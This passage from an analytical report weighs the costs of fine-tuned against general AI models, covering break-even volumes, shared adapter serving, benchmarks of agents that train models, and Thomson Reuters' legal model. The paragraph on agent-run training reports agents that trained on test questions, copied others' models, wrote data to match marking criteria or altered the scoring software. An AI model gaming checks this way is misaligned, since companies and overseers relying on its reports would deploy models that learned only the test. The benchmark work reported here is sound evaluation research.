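Ambitious projects cost far more. At Fireworks's list price of $15 per chip-hour, Harvey's two months of training for Tenet would cost about $3.2 million, though Harvey may have paid less.

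For a small fine-tuning project, people's time costs more than computing. Experts have to choose or correct the examples, engineers prepare them and compare training methods, and someone checks the finished model on cases it has never seen. As an illustration, 200 hours of this work at $150 an hour would cost $30,000. A company with clean records and an automatic test could spend much less.

The company must also repeat some of the work when it switches to a better base model. If it switches every six months and spends the full amount each time, the project costs $5,000 a month.

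Hosting costs extra unless a provider will serve the tuned model and charge by the token. Together AI, another hosting company, rents an H100 chip for $5.49 an hour, or roughly $3,950 for a 30-day month. One chip is enough for a small model, but Mozilla recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. At $8 an hour each, the lowest chip rate Fireworks lists, 64 chips would cost about $369,000 a month.

### The break-even volume

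Let $F$ be the fixed monthly cost of the specialised model, $c_s$ its cost per request, and $c_g$ the cost per request of the general model. For $V$ requests a month, the general model costs $c_g V$ and the specialised one costs $F + c_s V$. The two are equal when

$$V^* = \frac{F}{c_g - c_s}$$

The break-even volume is thus the fixed monthly cost divided by the saving on each request. With a rented chip, $c_s$ is zero until the chip is full, because the rent is the same however many requests it handles. The example gives these results, with caching for both general models:

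| How the company hosts its tuned model | Fixed cost per month | Break-even against Fable 5.2 | Break-even against Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the token | $5,000 | 286,000 requests | 27 million requests |
| On one rented chip | $8,950 | 509,000 requests | 32 million requests |

A company that needs frontier quality could reach the first of those volumes with about 10,000 requests a day. Intercom's Fin, which handles two million conversations a week, is far above that level. But if Haiku is good enough, the company needs about a hundred times as many requests.

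One chip may not be able to handle 32 million requests a month, or about 12 per second around the clock. If a chip running at full capacity handles fewer than 5.4 requests of this size per second, its rent alone costs more per request than Haiku does. The tuned model would then be more expensive than Haiku at any volume, because more requests would require more chips.

At the other extreme, the contract firm would pay $24 a month for three hundred requests of this size with Fable 5.2, even without caching.

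### When prices fall or requests come unevenly

With a rented chip, halving the price of the general model doubles the break-even volume. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra in September, and $1 for cached input. At those prices, the example task would have cost 2.8 cents. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, it costs 1.92 cents. This price drop, which the company with the tuned model could not control, raised the break-even volume from about 320,000 requests a month to 466,000 in two months.

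The effect is stronger when the two prices are already close. With per-token pricing, the tuned model saves $0.185 per 1,000 requests compared with Haiku. If Haiku's price halved, the saving would shrink to $0.045 and the break-even volume would rise from 27 million to 111 million requests. Hosting prices may also fall, but the experts' time probably won't get cheaper.

Frontier prices don't always fall. GPT-6 Astra launched at twice the input price of GPT-5.5, so a company that always wants the best general model may end up paying more. The price of a given level of ability falls more reliably, and that is the relevant price for a fixed task such as sorting messages.

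Uneven traffic raises the cost per request more on a rented chip than on a general model. Fireworks bills for dedicated chips by the second and by default switches off a deployment after an hour without use. This saves money for an office that closes at night, but a company that sends one request every 50 minutes, around the clock, would never trigger the shutoff. At $8 an hour, it would pay $5,760 a month for 864 requests, or $6.67 each, while Fable would charge 8 cents per request. A company with busy periods also needs enough chips for Monday morning and may still be paying for them on Sunday.

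General models, too, cost more per request when traffic is sparse, because the stored prompt expires between requests. If a company paid to store its instructions with every request and never reused them, each Fable request would cost 9.6 cents instead of 1.76. Longer storage mostly solves this. With OpenAI's 12-hour option, storing 8,000 tokens twice a day for a month costs $9.60.

### Many adapters on one chip

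Serving many specialised models used to be wasteful because each needed its own chips. A hundred lightly used models on a hundred H100s would cost $395,000 a month at Together's price, with most of the chips idle most of the time. The chips would be inefficient even when in use, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and this takes about as long for one request as for dozens. A model with few users rarely has dozens of requests to process together.

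Adapters made it possible to share. If every specialised model consists of the same base weights $W$ plus its own small matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$, then the output for request $i$, with input $x_i$, is

$$y_i = Wx_i + B_iA_ix_i$$

(leaving out LoRA's scaling factor). The chip calculates the first term for all requests in a batch together, whichever models they are for, and adds the small second term separately for each. Each request specifies which adapter to use, as Doubleword explains. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a hundred rank-16 adapters together hold fewer numbers than the matrix.

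S-LoRA, a research system from 2023, extended this to thousands of adapters. It keeps them all in the computer's main memory and copies to the chip only the ones that current requests need. The S-LoRA paper reports up to four times the throughput of existing software with basic support for adapters.

Companies adopted the idea early. Fireworks AI says Cresta, which sells AI for contact centres, put thousands of adapters on one cluster running a Mistral-based model, at a hundredth of the cost of its earlier GPT-4 setup. That comparison dates from December 2023, when GPT-4 was very expensive, and much of the saving must have come from switching to a smaller model.

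Hosts now sell shared serving as a standard service. According to *Are there extra fees for serving fine-tuned models?*, Fireworks AI allows up to 100 adapters per deployment. Its *Deploying Trained Models* reports that the first token often takes 10% to 30% longer to arrive with an adapter than with the base model, and that the chip can handle less peak traffic. Speed depends much more on the number of simultaneous requests than on the number of adapters.

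Sharing also rules out the compressed number formats that many base models use by default, so the base weights take up more memory. A customer can avoid these drawbacks by merging one adapter into the base weights, but the merged model needs its own deployment. Paying by the token is cheapest for a small customer, but Fireworks AI offers that only for adapters on certain base models.

If a hundred tuned models share one of Together's chips, hosting costs about $40 a month per model instead of $3,950. For a company with modest traffic, the $5,000 a month for people's time is then nearly the whole fixed cost.

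### Can an agent do the training?

Gradient Flow counts more than 25 startups building tools for reinforcement fine-tuning and reports that some platforms now automate parts of the process, from finding a model's mistakes to training the model to avoid them. If a general model could run the whole process unaided, specialisation might become cheap enough for companies with far fewer requests.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It gave each agent a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent received no training data or starter code, so it had to find or create its own data, choose a method and hand in a trained model. There were 28 combinations of four base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice.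 Agents could not train on the test questions or substitute another model, and a run received the base model's score if a second AI model detected cheating.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It started with 203,000 examples, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours. Claude cut the set to 20,000, fixed a missing file and, with 48 minutes left, started another round with 30,000. Gemma had solved none of the problems before training and solved 37% afterwards. The fees to Anthropic were $4.62.

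Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in early 2026, trained models that averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained for general use. With a few examples in a plain prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%, so ten hours of training by the agent beat in-context adaptation by only about five points.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, whereas Google's own version scored 67%. Google had trained its model for many purposes, so this doesn't mean that the agent was the better engineer. But companies want specialised models for narrow targets like this one. The agent was also inconsistent. It averaged only 31% on the same test across all four base models, and its results varied widely between runs.

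Newer agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a November paper, reports scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B:

| Agent | Average | Function calling | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0.0% | 76.4% |
| Developer's own training | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% |

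GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, while Opus 4.6 closed 36% across all four models. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is large for eight months. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Kimi K3 scored zero on function calling, so an agent can still fail completely on one task and do well on another.

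Researchers are also building better tools for these agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one system that organises the agent's attempts at assembling data and another that sets out each stage of the work as an explicit procedure. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks for training a model to do post-training.

In *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects that within two years AI models will be able to take an objective, find an open-weight model and improve it for that purpose. He foresees an era of short-lived custom systems. The price already fits that forecast. A full set of 28 runs with Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 in chip rental, or roughly $55 per trained model.

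PostTrainBench supplies a finished test with known answers, though, so it leaves out the expensive part. A company has to build its own test and keep the answers away from the agent. In Rank and colleagues' experiments, some agents trained on the test questions or downloaded a model someone else had trained. Clark lists subtler cases, in which Kimi K2.5 read the marking criteria for the health test and wrote training data to match them, and a Codex agent altered the scoring software. A company that trusted such an agent's own report could deploy a model that had learned only the test.

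If an agent took over the engineering, which is half of the 200 hours in the example, but not the experts' work, the project would still cost about $15,000. With that cost spread over six months and hosting billed by the token, the break-even volume against Fable 5.2 would fall from 286,000 requests a month to 143,000.

Agents could save more when the base model changes. If the old examples are still correct, the company can have an agent train the new model and spend its own time only on testing. With 20 hours of testing every six months, the fixed cost would fall to about $500 a month. The break-even volume would fall to 29,000 requests against Fable 5.2, or 2.7 million against Haiku 5.5. A busy customer-service team could reach 29,000 requests. The contract firm, with its $24 bill, would still be better off keeping its rules in the prompt.

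## What companies deploy, and how the forecasts have fared

Training is most worthwhile for a company with heavy traffic and private material, and Thomson Reuters has both. It owns the legal databases Westlaw and Practical Law and the Reuters news agency, and it sells lawyers an AI assistant called CoCounsel. In August 2026 it launched Thomson, a specialised model that cost about $40 million to develop. Two months later, Thomson handled 5% to 10% of CoCounsel's inference (running models), and other companies' models still handled much of the rest.

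It is harder to say how typical this is, because most published usage figures count providers, open-weight models or small models, and very few show how many companies use fine-tuned models.

### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

Joel Hron, the company's technology chief, told Lorica that it began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The models got better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others.

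*Thomson*, the company's technical report (Chen, Parker and colleagues), describes the method that replaced this. The company started from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. It had changed its base model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026). The company first retrained Qwen to give more neutral answers on politically contested subjects, then continued the model's pre-training on 200 billion tokens selected from more than 19 trillion. About a third of this text came from the company's own documents, a third was synthetic text based on those documents, and a third was general material to limit forgetting.

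Gentle training failed at this stage too. LoRA, smaller training steps and shorter runs all reduced forgetting, but they reduced what the model learned by a similar amount. After the later stages of training, none of these versions was better than a model that had skipped continued pre-training altogether. The researchers therefore trained all the weights hard and then averaged the result with the weights from before:

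$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = m\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

If $m$ is 0.3, the merged model keeps 30% of the change in each weight. Combining strong training with a small $m$ worked best, and the merged model was better at both specialist and general tasks than a model without continued pre-training.

Next, the researchers taught the model to apply what it had learned. A language model wrote questions that particular documents could answer, so lawyers didn't have to write the answers. In one method, the model in training saw only the question, while a second model, which was given the document, provided hints as the first one reasoned. The researchers then trained the first model on pairs of better and worse answers. They avoided ordinary supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage because it quickly damaged the model's general abilities.

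Finally, the model was trained by reinforcement learning to do legal research with the company's own search tools. The training rewarded complete answers and citations that supported the model's claims. During one stage, the share of claims with a supporting citation rose from about 47% to 65% in a smaller version of the model.

The final training run took about 88,000 chip-hours and cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the $40 million total, which also covered staff, legal experts, outside partners and earlier experiments. Chief executive Steve Hasker explained in Artificial Lawyer's *TR CEO Steve Hasker on Thomson 1.0* (2026) that the total does not include the purchase of Safe Sign, a startup whose scientists were already building a legal model. CoCounsel has over a million customers by the company's count, so the $40 million comes to about $40 per customer, and few law firms could spread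 the cost so widely.

### What the training added

Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with its base model and with several general models. These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Tests | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| General abilities | 73.5 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| Coding (part of general abilities) | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
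| All tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Thomson nearly matched Opus 4.8 overall. Its scores were furthest below Qwen's in coding and in robustness, one of the safety measures, where Thomson scored 60.3 and Qwen 66.7. The tests did not include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were available and appear in the report's cost comparison.

The overall gain is also weaker evidence of what the legal training achieved than it seems. More than half of it comes from two of the 24 scores, political neutrality (which rose from 51.5 to 97.3) and work with long documents (from 53.0 to 75.3). Most of both improvements had appeared after the political retraining, before continued pre-training on the company's documents began. Results on seven public legal tests are better evidence. Thomson averaged 69.6 on these, compared with 63.2 for Qwen and 72.5 for Opus 4.8.

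Thomson Reuters (2026) says its training and experts produced gains "that content access alone does not". Its own results support this only modestly. On legal research reports written with the same tools, Qwen without further training scored 87.3 and Thomson scored 88.9. Thomson's reports were more complete, but sources supported a slightly smaller share of their claims. The gains were larger in tax and journalism, at just under four points each.

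A stronger argument for the training is that it saved computation. Chen and colleagues had Qwen without this training answer each question three times and then combine the answers, which took four calls. It averaged 71.2 on four groups of tests, while Thomson scored 71.9 with a single call. A company that answers millions of questions could save a lot of money this way, even if its model were no better than a general one that used several calls per question.

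The company also ran a blind study in which 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 questions and compared the models' answers. They preferred Thomson to rivals including GPT-5.6 Sol in 53% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the rival, and preferred the rival in 29% to 33%. However, Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while the other models could search only the web.

To find out how much the databases mattered, the researchers removed them and left only the news search. On legal questions, the editors preferred the full system to this version by 57% to 24%. But they had almost no preference between the full system and a version labelled "model only", choosing the full system 41% of the time and the other 40%. The study therefore shows that lawyers liked the product, but not whether this was due to the training or the databases.

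*Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an outside summary of the project, concludes that Thomson Reuters will have to persuade customers to pay for a relatively small improvement. The company may gain more from controlling the model and running it cheaply than from better answers.

### One job among many

CoCounsel uses Thomson mainly for Tabular Analysis, a feature for reviewing large sets of documents, such as all the contracts of a company a client wants to buy. Thomson is the default there, but a customer's administrators can switch to another model. For other work, CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with some smaller ones.

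Hasker expects Thomson to cost significantly less than frontier models if the company can keep its chips almost fully in use. If this first use goes well, he plans to move more of CoCounsel's functions to Thomson. The company is also talking to law firms that might run Thomson on their own systems and train it further on their own data.

Lorica found the same division of work elsewhere. Cursor offers its Composer models alongside other companies' models, and C3 AI uses Narwhal for work specific to its own software. Reddit trained a moderation model and reports that it misses fewer threats. The model does work that several models used to do, so specialisation can sometimes reduce the number of models a company runs.

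More companies are trying fine-tuned models. The research firm Forrester lists the insurer Travelers, which has a model for underwriting, and Optimizely, which has several for marketing. Forrester says the moment for fine-tuned models "has finally arrived", but it describes their development and release at most companies as "still a relative trickle". Databricks and ServiceNow have stopped developing their own general models, but their customers can still use those of other developers.

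### What the usage figures count

The largest set of usage data comes from Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on records from more than a thousand customers, mostly from March 2026. Datadog sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it benefits if companies believe these systems are complicated. Its customers also use cloud services more than most companies do.

OpenAI had a 63% share among these customers, down from 75% a year earlier, though the number using it had more than doubled. Over 70% used at least three models, and Alex Atallah, a co-founder of OpenRouter, gives a similar figure in the same report. OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one connection, so it too gains when companies use several models.

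None of these figures shows how many models were fine-tuned. A company with three models might be prompting three general ones, and a company that uses only OpenAI might have a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Datadog estimated that 69% of input tokens in March were system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer sends with each request. It also found that the amount of text in a typical customer's requests had more than doubled in a year. Companies were putting a lot of effort into adapting models through context, and many were paying too much for it, since only 28% of calls to models that support caching reused any stored text.

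In Datadog's records, 59% of requests to agents led to only one service call, and 18% led to three or more. Belcak and colleagues' case for small models assumes that agents split their work into many narrow calls. A single call can still be narrow enough for a small model, but most of these agents were not yet workflows in which several specialised models could share the work.

The best direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from a survey by the investment firm a16z of 100 executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies. The survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), found that large companies had moved away from fine-tuning toward writing better prompts and choosing different models for different tasks. Of the companies surveyed, 78% were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% were using Anthropic's.

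The firm has invested in OpenAI, which by then earned far more from general models than from fine-tuning. The sample was not random, and Wang and colleagues give no percentage for the move away from fine-tuning. They add that startups often deploy fine-tuned open-weight models, but the survey covered only large companies, so it can't support this. Both claims are plausible and fit with OpenAI's decision four months later to wind down its fine-tuning service.

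By contrast, spending appears to be shifting towards specialised models. Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, estimates that customers spent $1.6 billion on specialised models and $11.4 billion on general ones in 2025. It forecasts $4.9 billion and $23.4 billion for 2026, which would raise the specialised share of the two from 12% to 17%. Gartner (2025) had estimated that specialised models made up about 5% of spending in 2024.

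By this measure, specialised models are gaining share quickly, though from a low starting point. General models still account for most of the growth in dollars, at $11.9 billion in 2026 compared with $3.3 billion for specialised ones. These figures are rough, as Gartner raised its estimate for specialised models in 2025 from $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion between the two reports. Spending may also understate how much specialised models are used, because they are often cheaper to run.

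### The companies that sell training

Investors are betting that demand for custom models will grow. On November 18, 2026, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, a startup that helps companies train open-weight models on their own data and then run them. The sale still needs regulatory approval, and it should close between February and April 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Palo Alto Networks débourse 4,5 milliards de dollars pour s'offrir Applied Compute*.

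Former OpenAI researchers founded Applied Compute in 2025. It reached $100 million in annualised revenue within 18 months, according to ITPro's *Palo Alto Networks acquires Applied Compute in hybrid AI push*, and investors had valued it at $3.25 billion weeks before its sale to Palo Alto Networks. Its customers include Microsoft and DoorDash.

That is fast growth, but $100 million is less than half a per cent of what Gartner expects customers to spend on general models this year. The purchase price is about 45 times annual revenue, so it mostly reflects hopes of future growth. Palo Alto Networks also wanted the research team for its own products. CIOL's *Palo Alto Networks Bets $4.5 Billion On Applied Compute* reports that the company was already training models for more than 35 specialised uses in security. Palo Alto Networks doesn't expect these models to displace general ones. Its chief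 executive, Nikesh Arora, says that every large company will run a mix of open and closed models.

Fireworks AI is much bigger. It reported in July that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion, according to Inc. Russia. But Fireworks hosts open-weight models whether or not anyone has fine-tuned them, and its revenue includes what customers pay to run a model such as Kimi K3 unmodified. The revenue is therefore better evidence of demand for open-weight models than for specialised ones.

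Fireworks co-founder Chenyu Zhao makes a similar case for mixed systems. He advises companies to launch a product on an expensive general model, which reduces the technical risk, and to adapt cheaper models once the product has 10,000 to 100,000 users. At that point, he says, the monthly AI bill can reach $10,000 to $100,000. A company spending $100,000 a month could easily justify a small training project, but one spending $10,000 might not if a cheap general model would do.

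Using open weights on someone else's servers also doesn't guarantee privacy. In the autumn, Fireworks disclosed two security breaches in which attackers accessed customers' data, including Notion's and Uber's.

Other services are making training easier to buy. Reddit built its moderation model with Amazon's Nova Forge, which gives customers partly trained versions of Amazon's models and runs the training for them. Bridgewater used Thinking Machines' Tinker for its document filter. Both projects succeeded, but two examples don't show how many companies buy training.

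### Scoring the forecasts

In *The Future of AI is Specialized* (December 2023), one of the earliest forecasts, the fine-tuning company Predibase predicted a "near future" in which specialised, fine-tuned models would be ubiquitous. It gave no date and no measure of ubiquity, but three years later fine-tuned models are not ubiquitous in any ordinary sense of the word.

The reasoning behind the forecast is easier to check. Predibase expected companies to build prototypes with general models, collect data from their use, and then switch to specialised ones, because general models would usually cost too much at production volumes. Cursor and Intercom roughly followed this path. But in March 2026, the most common model in Datadog's records was still GPT-4o, a general model almost two years old. Predibase underestimated how far the price of general models would fall and how many companies would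 be content to keep using one that worked.

Gartner's best-known forecast, published in *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI*, is that more than half of the generative AI models that companies use will be specific to an industry or business function by 2027, up from about 1% in 2023. The forecast falls due in less than four weeks if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or in almost 13 months if it means by the end of the year.

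Gartner seems to have lost some confidence in the date. When Gartner (2025) repeated the forecast in July 2025, the starting figure was still 1%, but now for 2024, which would mean no progress in a year. By October, Gartner had moved the deadline to 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner predicts the technologies set to transform 2026*.

Even with a firm date, the forecast would be hard to score because it counts models. Suppose a law firm prompts Claude and GPT directly, and also buys Tenet from Harvey, CoCounsel with the Thomson model, and a customer-service agent that runs on Intercom's Apex. Three of its five main models are specialised, which satisfies the forecast, although the firm has trained no models itself and may do nearly all its work with Claude. Gartner would have to say whether it counts models inside purchased software, and whether a thousand adapters on one base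 model count as a thousand models. Spending is easier to define, and specialised models account for far less than half of it.

That April, Gartner (2025) made the bolder forecast that by 2027 companies would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models, which would give the small models at least 75% of combined use. Thomson, which is not a small model, accounts for 5% to 10% of use in a single product that suits it unusually well. Coding autocomplete might reach 75% if Gartner counted requests, because Cursor's specialised model answers hundreds of millions of short ones a day. It would be much less likely to do so by tokens, since one long job for a general agent can use as many tokens as thousands of completions. The forecast can be resolved only if Gartner specifies the unit, and on present evidence it looks likely to fail if use is measured by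 tokens or spending.

In October 2025, Voss predicted that in 2026 companies seeking better margins would "start training and fine tuning small models again". The post set no threshold, but it was right if read as a prediction that more companies would train models. Thomson, Tenet and Apex all appeared in 2026, and sellers of model training grew quickly.

Voss's forecast was less accurate about size. Thomson has 397 billion weights, Composer 2's base has about a trillion, and Tenet's has 2.8 trillion. These companies chose large models to approach frontier quality on difficult work, while small general models became cheap enough to use for many of the simple jobs Voss had in mind. Fine-tuning had a modest revival in 2026, but it was hardly the year of fine-tuned small models.

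Hron expects the Thomson model to take "a bigger and bigger share of the tokens" in CoCounsel. He gave no date either, but his forecast would be easier to check than the others because the company can measure the share exactly. An interviewer could ask him next autumn whether it has passed 10%.
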